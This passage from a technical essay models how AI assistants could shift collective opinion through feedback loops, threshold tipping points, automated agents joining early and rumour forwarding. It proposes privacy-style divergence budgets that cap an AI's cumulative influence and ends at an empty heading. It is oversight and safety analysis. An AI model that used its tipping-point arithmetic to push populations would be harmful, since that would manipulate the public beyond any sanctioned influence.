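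Contracts let a developer replace a model without analysing the whole loop again, provided the new model meets the old contract. Their weakness is that society can't promise anything, so its "contract" is an empirical claim that someone has to test. Saoud and colleagues also don't address how to derive the parts' contracts from a requirement on the whole, which an operator has to do when it sets caps.

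### Opinions that are neither true nor false

Bos and Bosi's model applies only to questions with a known true answer, such as how many people a reactor accident killed. Whether a country should build reactors is not such a question. The model's measure of distortion also ignores the direction of errors, so if half the population errs one way and half the other, the errors add up instead of cancelling. A limit on distortion is therefore not a limit on the shift in mean opinion. Finally, the equations are an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so they can show that distortion starts to grow but not where it stops.

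The same kind of loop can model contested opinions if people's original opinions take the place of the truth and stubbornness takes the place of checking. Under the averaging rule, social amplification is 1. Suppose stubbornness is 0.1, the AI's share of what people hear is 0.3, and each version of the AI repeats the average opinion in its training data plus a lean of f. Then K is 0.63 and J is 0.27. The loop is stable, but the mean opinion still moves by 0.27f/(1 − 0.9) = 2.7f.

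If the developer instead keeps every version within f of the original average opinion, the mean moves by at most 0.27f/(1 − 0.63), or about 0.73f. A collective constraint of 0.02 therefore allows a lean of about 0.027 relative to original opinion, but only about 0.007 relative to the training data, because the training data shift as opinion does. A developer who checks only that a model reflects its training data faithfully would be using the weaker kind of cap.

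Even an AI with no lean can move opinion if some groups supply more of its training data than others. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that repeats a weighted average of people's beliefs back to them. In the paper's model, people are not stubborn and always end in agreement, but the AI changes how much each person's starting belief counts towards it.

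Suppose two equally influential groups start at 0.3 and 0.7, and members of each give 80% of their attention to their own group. Without AI, they would agree on 0.5. Now suppose everyone gives the AI a weight of 0.2, 80% of its training data comes from the group that started at 0.3, and it updates halfway towards its current data each round. Both groups end at about 0.45, so the AI has moved the mean by about 0.05 without adding any opinion of its own.

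Acemoglu and colleagues also ask whether such an AI can bring people closer to a true value. They find that if the AI updates too quickly, no single choice of training weights improves learning across a range of plausible networks and adoption patterns. Such a choice does exist if the AI updates slowly, or if it is replaced with several AIs that each specialise in a topic or community. This result again depends on there being a true value, unlike the shift towards the group that supplies more data.

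### Evidence from real loops

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of the loop in a year of real chatbot use, using WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's GPT models. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. If people and models were reinforcing each other's ideas, this diversity should fall, and fall faster after each switch to a model version trained on newer human data.

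Diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version switches with enough data. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after version switches, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. The study measures which concepts people mention, not which side they take, so it can't show how far any opinion moved.

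Qiu and colleagues' theoretical model also has a loop gain. One AI learns from many users, and each user treats its answers as independent evidence, although they partly repeat the user's own earlier view, so users count the same evidence repeatedly. The loop gain is the number of users times the AI's trust in each user times each user's trust in the AI. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 in both directions, it is 1. Above 1, the group becomes certain of a false value. The researchers note that people tend to trust each source less as groups grow, so a large population doesn't automatically exceed the threshold.

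They also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano, that consulted an "authority" whose views came from the agents themselves. On each of four contested topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. This shows that language models can behave this way when told to consult an authority and update their views, but real people are also influenced by friends, newspapers and their own experiences.

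There is firmer experimental evidence that training an AI on people's judgements and then showing people its answers can increase their bias, even after one round. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average. The answers were slightly biased. An image classifier trained on them became more biased than the people, and new participants who saw its answers became more biased than they had been at the start. The bias didn't grow in the same way when people interacted only with other people. But the AI was not a language model, and judging faces is very different from holding a political view.

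Research on models trained on text from other models gives some reason for optimism. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) reviews findings that repeatedly reusing such text can reduce diversity, but that retraining can remain stable if real data accumulate or someone verifies the text before reuse. This verification plays the same role as the filter in Bos and Bosi's model.

None of these studies measures carry-over or injection in a real population. Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies with their own chatbots could get better evidence by randomising what users see and following them for longer. Such a trial would have to span several retrainings, because distortion in an unstable loop can fall for several rounds before it rises.

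## Tipping points, and WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

Under the averaging rule, twice the push produces twice the shift, so an operator can measure the response to a small push and scale it up. Some political behaviour doesn't work that way. Many people will join a march, sign a petition or defend a reactor in public only once enough others have done so, and each of them either does it or doesn't. A population like this can sit close to a tipping point, and a cap that has held for years can then fail all at once. (As before, worked numbers are derivations unless a named paper supplies them.)

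### A hundred people in a square

The classic example comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person joins in. He imagines 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 people riot.

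If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends with one person. Granovetter observes that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the crowds are almost identical. Their average thresholds are 49.50 and 49.51.

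An AI system could cause the same jump in reverse. Suppose Ann and Ben are the two people with threshold 2 in the second crowd. If an assistant makes Ann slightly bolder, so that her threshold falls to 1, the riot grows from one person to 100.

Any cap above zero on how far one person's threshold may move, however tight, will fail to protect some crowd. Ann's willingness to riot can presumably take any value, so she may be only just unwilling to join a lone rioter, and then almost any push is enough. A limit on how much an exchange may change the probability of someone's behaviour can still give a guarantee.

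Such finely balanced crowds are rare. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) assumes that one person is certain to start rioting and that everyone else's threshold is drawn at random from the whole range. On average, the share of a crowd of N people who end up rioting is then about √(π/(2N)), or 12.5% for a crowd of 100. In this model, a crowd of 100 has a 37% chance that nobody follows the instigator and only a 1% chance that everybody does.

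Friendship also changes the outcome. Granovetter ran simulations in which people gave more weight to what their friends did. The riot of 100 usually shrank to a single rioter, while the riot of one rarely grew beyond five or ten people.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, dropped the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their model, people become more likely to join as the crowd approaches their threshold, and have a 50% chance of joining when it gets there. At the lower of their two main noise levels, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of joining a lone rioter, against 50% for someone with a threshold of 1, so changing one person's threshold matters much less. They found that this largely removed the extreme sensitivity to who happens to be in the crowd, but that a little randomness could also start a riot in a crowd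 with too few instigators.

So one person's threshold will seldom decide what a country does. A slight push to everyone in the same direction is a greater danger for caps.

### How close a population is to tipping

Let r be the share of the population that has joined, and F(r) the share whose threshold is r or lower. Granovetter's rule is that

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

The movement stops growing when r equals F(r), because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already joined.

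What happens after a small push depends on f, the density of people about to switch. If another 1% of the population joining would bring in a further 0.9%, f is 0.9. Suppose the assistant's direct effect is to make a share u of the population join who otherwise wouldn't have. They bring in f·u more, who bring in f²·u more, and so on:

u + fu + f²u + … = u / (1 − f)

The amplification factor is therefore 1/(1 − f). It is 2 if f is 0.5, 10 if f is 0.9 and 100 if f is 0.99, and it grows without limit as f approaches 1. The density f is the loop gain of this process.

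Caps can still work if they keep the assistant's direct effect small enough. Suppose the collective constraint allows the share of people who join to rise by at most D = 0.02, and f is at most 0.9 at every share from the present one to 0.02 above it. If the assistant's direct effect is at most 0.002, or two people in every thousand, the total effect stays within 0.02. The limit on f must hold over that whole range because f can change as people join.

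In his other main example, Granovetter gives 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25, and varies the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises, the final number of rioters grows gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2.

A large population whose thresholds have a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points is just short of that point. Without AI, 4% of people riot and f is 0.72, which gives a moderate amplification factor of 3.6. Suppose an assistant then lowers everyone's threshold by the same small amount.

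| Everyone's threshold falls by | Final share who riot |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% |
| 0.2 percentage points | 4.7% |
| 0.3 percentage points | 5.3% |
| 0.35 percentage points | Nearly 100% |

An operator who had tested only the first two pushes would have had little warning. The rise in rioting per point of push is about 3.3 for the first and 4.2 for the second, a difference the operator could easily mistake for noise.

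A longer trial might not help either. With a push of 0.35 points, the share of rioters rises slowly to about 6% over the first 50 rounds, takes more than a hundred rounds to get past that level, and then rises sharply. Granovetter also points out that nobody would blame the outcome on so small a cause, so an investigator might never suspect the assistant.

### Imitation, diversity and committed minorities

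The physicists Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, derive an amplification factor of the same form. In their model, each person chooses between two options based on a personal leaning, a pressure that affects everybody equally, and what others are doing. If imitation is weak, average opinion changes smoothly with the shared pressure, but by more than it would without imitation. If imitation is strong enough, a slow, steady rise in the pressure produces a sudden swing in opinion.

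They looked for signs of this in European birth rates, the spread of mobile phones and how applause dies away after concerts. If people didn't influence each other, a change that happened twice as fast at its peak would last half as long. With strong imitation, the model predicts that the peak speed is proportional to the duration raised to the power −2/3 instead of −1. The measured exponents were about −0.62 for birth rates, −0.71 for mobile phones and −0.64 for applause. Some of the applause also stopped abruptly.

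This supports the model, but the shape of a curve can't prove that imitation caused it. The researchers also tried American crime statistics, which varied too little between states to be informative. None of these data were about political opinion.

They conclude that a diverse population is less prone to sudden swings than a uniform one. This follows because the density f is lower when thresholds are more spread out. If thresholds follow a bell curve, the standard deviation must be at least about 50 percentage points to keep the amplification factor at 5 or below everywhere. With an average threshold of 50%, a spread that wide means about a third of people decide without looking to others. About one person in six would act whatever others did, and another one in six would never act.

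An AI system that made people's thresholds more alike could therefore bring a tipping point closer without changing the average threshold, so a cap on the average push wouldn't prevent it.

A system can also tip a population by adding people, or automated accounts, that act unconditionally. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in a follow-up with the same title as Fontanari's paper, give everyone else thresholds that cluster around the middle of the range. Their formula gives these outcomes:

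| Share who act unconditionally | Final share who act |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 11% | 22% |
| Just over 11.1% | 100% |

At the tipping point, where exactly one person in nine acts unconditionally, 25% of the population ends up acting. A few more activists bring in the remaining three quarters.

These figures assume an infinitely large population. In a finite one, people's thresholds vary by chance, so the tipping point is less sharp. As the population grows, the outcome at the tipping point approaches an even chance of stopping at about 25% or reaching everyone. The uncertain range around the tipping point shrinks with the square root of the population, so it is about a tenth as wide in a city of a million as in a town of 10,000. A collective constraint could, for example, limit the chance of a mass shift to 1%, but an operator near the tipping point would need to know the thresholds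 very accurately to meet it.

### Tipping points in the laboratory

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, produced tipping points in groups of real people. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', but every group quickly settled on a single name.

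The researchers then added confederates who always gave a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the population. They won over a few people, but by the last round only 6% of the other participants, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the others switched. In groups with 25% to 27% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the new name failed to spread in one but took over in the other because of a single additional confederate.

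The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In both cases, a reviewer reading individual exchanges would have seen a confederate typing the same name again and again. Limiting the number of confederates would have worked, but a limit on what each one could say would have had to be very strict to have an effect.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not universal. Earlier theoretical work suggested 10%, and observers of women's representation in corporate leadership suggested 30% or more. In the researchers' own model, the figure depends on how many past encounters people take into account. The experiment also paid people to agree on something none of them cared about, whereas people have reasons to keep their views on nuclear power even when they are in a minority.

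An operator might still be able to estimate where a tipping point lies. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Andreoni and colleagues (2021), in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point. Outside the laboratory, the operator would have to measure those features for each issue and measure them again as people changed.

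### AI agents that join sooner

Committed minorities can tip groups of AI agents too. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language models played a similar naming game. Once a group had settled on a name, a large enough minority of agents that always used another name could overturn it. How large the minority had to be depended on the model and on which name it was promoting. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports one population in which a committed 3% was enough to replace one convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%.

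These experiments included no people. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, asked what happens when AI agents make choices alongside humans. They started from two experiments that other researchers had run with people. In one, about 300 participants chose between carbon capture policies that differed in cost, timing and other features. In the other, a similar number chose between messaging apps. Participants saw how many of their peers or friends already supported or used each option, and they could also choose none.

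The researchers gave the same kinds of choices to five language models, all now older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They told each model to play a particular participant and gave it that person's age, gender, education and income, plus their political leaning in the policy experiment. From the choices, they estimated each real and simulated participant's threshold for every option, which is the share of others who would have to adopt the option before that participant would.

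All five models had lower average thresholds than the people they were imitating, in both experiments. In the policy experiment, an option's popularity accounted for 13% of the weight in people's choices, but 51% in GPT-3.5's and 30% in Claude's. GPT-5 mini was the exception, at 12%. The agents' thresholds clustered at the low end, whereas many people would join readily and many others would hardly ever join.

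Feng and colleagues then used the human and AI thresholds to simulate how adoption spreads through 18 real friendship networks from American schools, with between 25 and 1,877 students each. Each simulation started with 1% of the network as adopters. They ran 155,520 simulations, varying the network, the model, the share of AI agents, the option and the choice of first adopters. Adoption rose with the share of AI agents in both experiments. When 20% of a network consisted of GPT-3.5 agents, energy policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in an all-human network, and messaging apps gained 2.22 times as many users.

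These totals include the agents, so they don't show how many more people joined. The total rises if the agents adopt readily, even if people ignore them. The simulations also assume that people give an AI agent's choice the same weight as a friend's, but they may weigh it differently if they know it is an AI. And the agents were imitating survey participants, whereas a real assistant would act on its user's instructions.

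The mechanism could still work under a cap on persuasion, because the agents in these simulations never argue with anybody. They adopt sooner than the people they replace, and each adoption makes the option look more popular to their neighbours. Suppose Ann lets an assistant sign petitions for her, and it signs anything that 10% of her friends have signed. The assistant may never change Ann's opinion, but it can help to push her friend Ben past his threshold for signing.

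### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp has tried to control collective behaviour by limiting single exchanges. Its users can forward a message to several chats at once, including group chats. The original limit was 256 chats, according to *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* by de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues. WhatsApp has since lowered it several times.

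| Date | Most chats a user could forward a message to at once |
|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 |
| July 2018 (test) | 20 worldwide, 5 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 worldwide |
| April 2020 | 5, or 1 if the message was "highly forwarded" |

WhatsApp announced the test on July 19, 2018, in *More changes to forwarding* (2018), and said the limit was lower in India because people there forwarded more messages, photos and videos than anywhere else. Fortune (2019) gave the worldwide test limit as 20 and reported that rumours about child abductions had spread through WhatsApp in India and led to lynchings. On January 21, 2019, WhatsApp extended India's limit of five to everyone.

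The last change came on April 7, 2020, after several hoaxes, including one that linked the COVID-19 outbreak to 5G phone networks. It applied to messages forwarded more than five times (MacRumors, 2020).

WhatsApp's limits avoid some of the difficulties of a cap on AI influence. Software on the phone can count the chats a message is forwarded to, so the company doesn't need to measure anyone's opinion or decide which messages are false. It couldn't read the messages anyway, because WhatsApp encrypts them so that only the sender and the recipients can.

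But the limit applies to each exchange, not to each user. As MacRumors pointed out, someone can still forward a message to many people by repeating the action. Forwarding to 20 chats takes four actions under a limit of five, and 20 under a limit of one. This repetition is a nuisance for most people but not much of an obstacle for a determined campaigner.

WhatsApp said in its April 2020 announcement that the earlier limits had reduced the total number of forwards by 25% worldwide. Three weeks later, a company spokesperson told TechCrunch that the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% since the limit of one took effect (The Jakarta Post, 2020).

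Neither figure measures how many people saw or believed a false rumour. The 25% fall is much smaller than the cut in the limit, probably because most people had never forwarded anything to more than five chats. The 70% fall comes from comparing two periods a few weeks apart, and WhatsApp had just reported an unusual surge in forwarding, so part of the fall might have happened anyway as the surge passed. Introducing the new limit in randomly chosen regions first would have been more informative.

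### Simulated rumours in public groups

De Freitas Melo and colleagues tested the limits in simulations built on real WhatsApp groups. Most conversations on the app are private, but anyone with an invitation link can join a public group. The researchers joined public groups that discussed politics in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and recorded the messages from 60 days before each country's 2018 or 2019 election until 15 days after it. The data cover about 17,000 users in 414 groups in Brazil, 363,000 users in 5,839 groups in India, and 8,000 users in 217 groups in Indonesia.

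They followed images, because people usually pass these on unaltered. About 80% of the images that appeared more than once were gone within two days, but some were still circulating after two months.

The researchers then simulated the spread of a rumour with a model borrowed from epidemiology. Each user either hasn't seen the rumour, has seen it but not shared it, or has shared it. A user who shares the rumour sends it to a limited number of their groups. Every member of those groups sees it and may then share it too. The researchers compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups. They didn't simulate the limit of one because WhatsApp introduced it after they published the study.

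Lower limits slowed the rumour. In one part of the paper, de Freitas Melo and colleagues put the slowdown at a factor of ten. In the conclusion, they say a limit of five delayed the rumour by up to a factor of 100 compared with a limit of 256. But they also conclude that the limits don't prevent highly viral content from quickly reaching the entire network.

That conclusion depends partly on how the model works. In the basic version, each simulation runs until every user has shared the rumour, so a limit can only delay it. In another version, the rumour dies out after a set number of steps. With a limit of five, a rumour that lasted 100 steps reached more than half of the users, and almost all users shared one that lasted 150 steps. This is better evidence that a limit of five isn't enough, but it assumes that a user who has seen the rumour has a 10% chance of sharing it at each step, which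 is high for an ordinary message.

The simulations also cover only public political groups. A rumour may spread more slowly among families and friends, who belong to fewer and smaller groups. The researchers argue that public groups still matter because their members pass political rumours on to private chats.

### Why a limit can delay a rumour without stopping it

One multiplication explains most of this. Suppose that everyone who shares a rumour sends it to as many groups as the limit allows, and that each reader either shares it once or never does. Early on, when few people have seen the rumour,

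new sharers per sharer = groups × readers per group × chance that a reader shares

This number is also a loop gain, so the rumour dies out if the value is below 1. Above 1, the rumour grows until it runs out of new readers. The results below assume 50 readers in each group.

| Limit on groups | 1% of readers share | 5% of readers share |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 640 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
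| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

If 1% of readers share a rumour, lowering the forwarding limit from five to one stops the rumour from growing. Under a limit of five, each sharer creates an average of 2.5 more. Under a limit of one, each creates an average of 0.5, so a rumour that starts with one person reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 sharers in total, including the first. This is the same formula as for a small push to a crowd, with f replaced by the number of new sharers each sharer creates.

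If each sharer reaches 50 readers under a limit of one, a rumour that 5% of readers share still gains 2.5 new sharers per sharer. WhatsApp can't lower the limit further without banning forwarding. A limit of one stops a rumour only if fewer than 2% of readers share it. At 1.9%, a rumour from one person gains about 20 sharers on average, while at 2.1% it can keep growing until it runs out of new readers. A limit is least able to stop the rumours that people are most eager to share, which are also the ones WhatsApp most wants to stop.

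Group size matters as much as the number of groups. If each member of a full group of 256 has a 1% chance of sharing the rumour, and can forward it to only one such group, each sharer leads to 2.56 new sharers on average, so the rumour grows. Limiting forwards to one group of at most 50 members would stop this rumour, but it would also restrict every school and neighbourhood group that passes on useful news. WhatsApp says much forwarding is helpful or harmless, from practical information to jokes and prayers.

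The limit of one also takes effect late, since it applies only to messages that people have forwarded many times. Suppose a rumour spreads under the limit of five for its first five rounds and under the limit of one after that. If 1% of readers share it, it has about 160 sharers when the stricter limit begins and gains about 100 more before it dies out. Such a rule stops a moderately viral rumour without affecting ordinary messages. If 5% of readers share the rumour, it keeps growing even under the limit of one.

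### What a delay is worth

People usually defend forwarding limits as a way to gain time. MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) describes the idea as slowing viral information to give the truth a chance to catch up.

The difference can be large. If we ignore that some readers will already have seen it, the rumour that 1% of readers share gains a million new sharers in the sixth round under a limit of 20, but only 244 under a limit of five. With the lower limit, a fact-checker who needs six rounds to publish a correction faces a local rumour instead of a national one. If a referendum takes place before the rumour has had time to spread, the delay has the same effect on the vote as stopping the rumour.

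Delaying a rumour helps only if somebody uses the time to stop it. De Freitas Melo and colleagues suggest that WhatsApp could temporarily stop the spread of suspect content, or of messages from suspect users, especially during elections. In their simulations, there is a period when many people have seen a rumour but few have shared it, and blocking further forwarding then would prevent most of the spread. But because WhatsApp can't read the messages, it would have to rely on users to report them.

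The period may also be short. In a simulation that used the real gaps between posts of the same image, a rumour in India reached 60% of users within 200 minutes, even with a forwarding limit of five. The Indian groups had a lot of automated posting, which may explain the speed.

Forwarding limits also don't change the chance that a reader shares a message, and AI could raise that chance. Suppose people use an AI writing tool to make their posts more engaging, and the share of readers who pass on a typical rumour rises from 1% to 2.5%. Under a limit of one, each sharer would lead to an average of 1.25 new sharers, up from 0.5. The rumour would now spread, even though every user obeyed the limit and the tool may not have changed the opinion expressed in any post.

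## Privacy-style budgets that hold on any network

Every cap so far has relied on some fact about people, such as how stubborn they are, whom they listen to, or how many of them are about to join a crowd. An operator rarely knows these facts. Researchers who protect personal data have a similar problem, because they can't know what an attacker has already found out or will do with the next statistic. They solved it by giving each use of the data a budget, so that the total loss of privacy stays within a limit whatever the attacker does. Dwork, in the survey *Differential privacy*, calls the ability to reason about this cumulative loss the key to the field's success. (The privacy theorems below come from the named papers. Their application to influence is a derivation from standard theorems, and so are the worked numbers unless a named paper supplies them.)

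### How privacy losses add up

Suppose a pollster asks Ann whether she has ever evaded tax. Ann uses a random number that only she can see to decide whether to answer truthfully, which she does with a probability of 75%, or to lie. A "yes" is then three times as likely if she has evaded tax as if she hasn't, which is only weak evidence against her. But the pollster can still estimate how many people in the country have evaded tax. If 30% have, about 40% will say yes, and the pollster can calculate the first figure from the second.

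This survey satisfies differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output:

Pr(output, given Ann's data) ≤ e^ε · Pr(output, given different data from Ann)

The number ε is the privacy loss. In the survey, e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) uses a survey of this kind as its first example. It is the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition.

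Data releases that are harmless on their own can do harm when combined. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who sees only the number of staff receiving prenatal care. If the count rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that she is pregnant.

Basic composition limits such accumulation. If the pollster asks Ann the same question five times, with fresh randomness each time, five yeses are 3⁵ = 243 times as likely if she has evaded tax than if she hasn't. The ratios multiply, so the losses add up to 5 × 1.1 = 5.5. Dwork and colleagues prove that the total loss never exceeds the sum of the separate losses, even if each question depends on the earlier answers.

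Steinke shows that this sum can't be improved if the guarantee has to cover every possible output. But the worst outputs are extremely rare, since the randomness has to fall the same way every time. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, proved a better bound, now called advanced composition, which allows a small probability δ that the loss is larger. For k uses with a loss of ε each, the total is at most

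ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k · ln(1/δ))

When ε is small, the second term dominates, so the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of uses. Suppose Ann answers 10,000 questions with a loss of 0.01 each, which means she tells the truth 50.25% of the time. Basic composition gives a total loss of 100, while advanced composition gives 6.3, with a one-in-a-million chance that the loss is higher. The second total is smaller because nearly half of her answers are false and cancel out most of the true ones.

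Differential privacy protects one person at a time. Dwork and colleagues also prove a group version, in which the privacy loss for one person is multiplied by the size of the group. This gives no useful protection for a whole country, and the pollster wouldn't want it to, because the survey is meant to measure the national rate. A collective constraint, by contrast, must prevent the AI from changing the national result, so an influence budget has to cover every exchange with everyone.

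### Stopping when the budget is spent

The early composition theorems assumed that an analyst fixes the number of questions and the privacy loss from each in advance. An AI company can't do that, since it doesn't know how often people will ask about nuclear power. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) lets the analyst choose both along the way. Its privacy filter checks each new question before the analyst asks it and halts the process if the total loss could exceed the budget. Its privacy odometer has no preset budget and keeps a running upper bound on the loss.

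The obvious filter adds up the losses incurred so far and stops at the limit. Rogers and colleagues prove that this is valid for basic composition. But if the analyst applies the advanced composition formula to the same running record, the guarantee can fail, because the analyst can use earlier answers to decide when to stop. Rogers and colleagues therefore construct a different filter, whose limit grows at the advanced rate but with larger constants. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) removes this increase in the constants.

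A filter therefore needs a proof for the particular measure of loss it adds up. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that for a more detailed measure of privacy, the natural filter can fail after only two steps.

Governments already use such budgets. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper on the 2020 US census, explains that composition lets policymakers treat privacy loss as a resource to divide among different statistics.

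### A budget for influence

To carry the idea over, compare the AI system with a baseline model, which is a model whose influence the regulator accepts. For each exchange, let P(y) be the probability that the AI gives answer y, given everything that has happened so far, and Q(y) the probability that the baseline model would give it. The exchange uses up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which Bos and Bosi use to measure distortion:

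sum over all answers y of P(y) · ln[P(y)/Q(y)]

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. If the AI answers exactly as the baseline would, the exchange uses 0 nats. If the baseline picks each of two slants half the time and the AI picks the first slant 60% of the time, the exchange uses 0.02 nats. Steinke explains that this quantity is known in privacy research as the average privacy loss.

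Three standard theorems turn a limit on each exchange into a limit on what happens to the country.

1. The chain rule says that the divergence between two versions of a long process is the sum of the average divergences at each step, given the steps before. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses it to split one overall budget into parts that add up. Here the process is the full record of every question, answer, conversation and news report. People's reactions add nothing to the sum, because Ann reacts to what she has read in the same way whichever model wrote it. Only the AI's answers count, so T exchanges of at most k nats each use at most T·k nats, even if each depends on all the earlier ones.
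2. The data-processing inequality says that nobody can make two processes easier to tell apart by working only from their results. A referendum result is a consequence of the record. Someone who sees only the result can't be better at guessing which model the country used than someone who has read every conversation. So whatever people do after reading the answers, the divergence between the two possible referendums is at most T·k. The privacy version of this theorem is that no later analysis of a private output can increase the privacy loss.
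3. Pinsker's inequality turns divergence into probability. If two processes differ by at most B nats, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(B/2).

Together they give

change in the probability of any collective outcome ≤ √(T·k/2)

The formula has no terms for stubbornness, network weights or thresholds. It holds whether people average, follow the median, react against each other or ignore distant views, and even at a tipping point. It also implies that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected mean opinion with the AI differs from that with the baseline by at most √(T·k/2).

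A filter works here too. The operator adds up the divergence of each exchange and switches to the baseline model before the total exceeds the budget. The sum stays valid even if the operator decides exchange by exchange how much of the budget to use, because the chain rule averages over every possible history. Users can keep asking questions after the switch, but they get the baseline's answers.

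Several companies can each have a budget without coordinating, because the budgets add up. If a regulator wants a total of 0.02 nats across ten companies, each gets 0.002.

### A million exchanges

Suppose the AI must not change the probability of any collective outcome by more than 0.1. The total budget is then 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 nats, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats per exchange if divided equally among a million exchanges.

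If the baseline picks one of two slants by a fair coin flip, and the AI picks the first with probability 0.5 + t, the exchange uses about 2t² nats of the budget. The budget limits t to at most 0.0001, so the AI may choose the first slant 50.01% of the time instead of 50%. A company could also stay within the budget by running an assistant that always favours nuclear power for 200 randomly chosen exchanges in a million and using the baseline for the rest.

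The permitted tilt is 0.1/√T.

| Exchanges | Permitted share of answers with the first slant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 50.1% |
| 1 million | 50.01% |
| 1 billion | 50.0003% |

The square root arises because random losses cancel, as they do in advanced composition. To give the same guarantee with basic composition, the operator would need a total ε of about 0.2, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per exchange. The AI could then choose the first slant only 50.00001% of the time, a thousandth of the earlier tilt.

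The stricter measure protects better against rare disasters. Suppose a violent uprising has a one-in-a-million chance under the baseline. A total ε of 0.2 would let the AI raise that chance by at most 22%. A divergence budget of 0.02 nats would let it rise to nearly 0.3%, making the uprising about 2,900 times as likely, though the change in probability would still be far less than 0.1. Similarly, Dwork and colleagues reject average measures of privacy because such measures permit a "lottery" that sacrifices a few people each time. A regulator worried about rare events would need a smaller divergence budget or a separate limit on the ratio of probabilities.

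An operator with access to both models can check the budget without surveying opinions or mapping friendships. A language model generates its answer one word or word fragment at a time, so the operator can compute both models' probabilities at each step and add up the divergence.

However, rounding alone can exceed a budget this small. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives that a small change in word probabilities uses up a budget of about half the variance of the change in log-probability. If rounding typically changes each word's probability by a thousandth of its value, it uses about 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats per word, or 25 times the allowance for a whole answer.

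### Why no rule could allow much more

A tilt of more than a hundredth of a percentage point could change the outcome in some societies, which is why the limit is so strict. Like Granovetter's crowd, a country might be so finely balanced that one more supporter sets off a mass shift. Suppose it tips towards nuclear power only if more than half of the million answers lean in favour. Under the baseline, the number of favourable answers is typically within about 500 of half a million, and the country tips with a probability of 50%.

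| Share of answers the AI slants in favour | Extra favourable answers, on average | Chance that the country tips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50.01% | 100 | 58% |
| 50.05% | 500 | 84% |
| 50.1% | 1,000 | 98% |
| 51% | 10,000 | Practically 100% |

The chance passes this example's 60% limit at a share of about 50.013%, so even a perfect theorem could allow only slightly more than the 50.01% that the divergence budget permits. Unless the operator can rule out a society of this kind, the safe tilt has to shrink as one over the square root of the number of exchanges.

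No real country counts chatbot answers and acts on the majority. Opinions also depend on the weather, scandals and gas prices, and this randomness hides small pushes. Suppose the number of favourable answers needed to tip the country varies with the news, with a standard deviation of 10,000. The AI could then make about 50.25% of its answers favourable before the chance of tipping passed 60%. That tilt is twenty times larger than under a simple majority count, but to rely on it the operator has to know how much chance affects the outcome.

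### The price of not knowing how people respond

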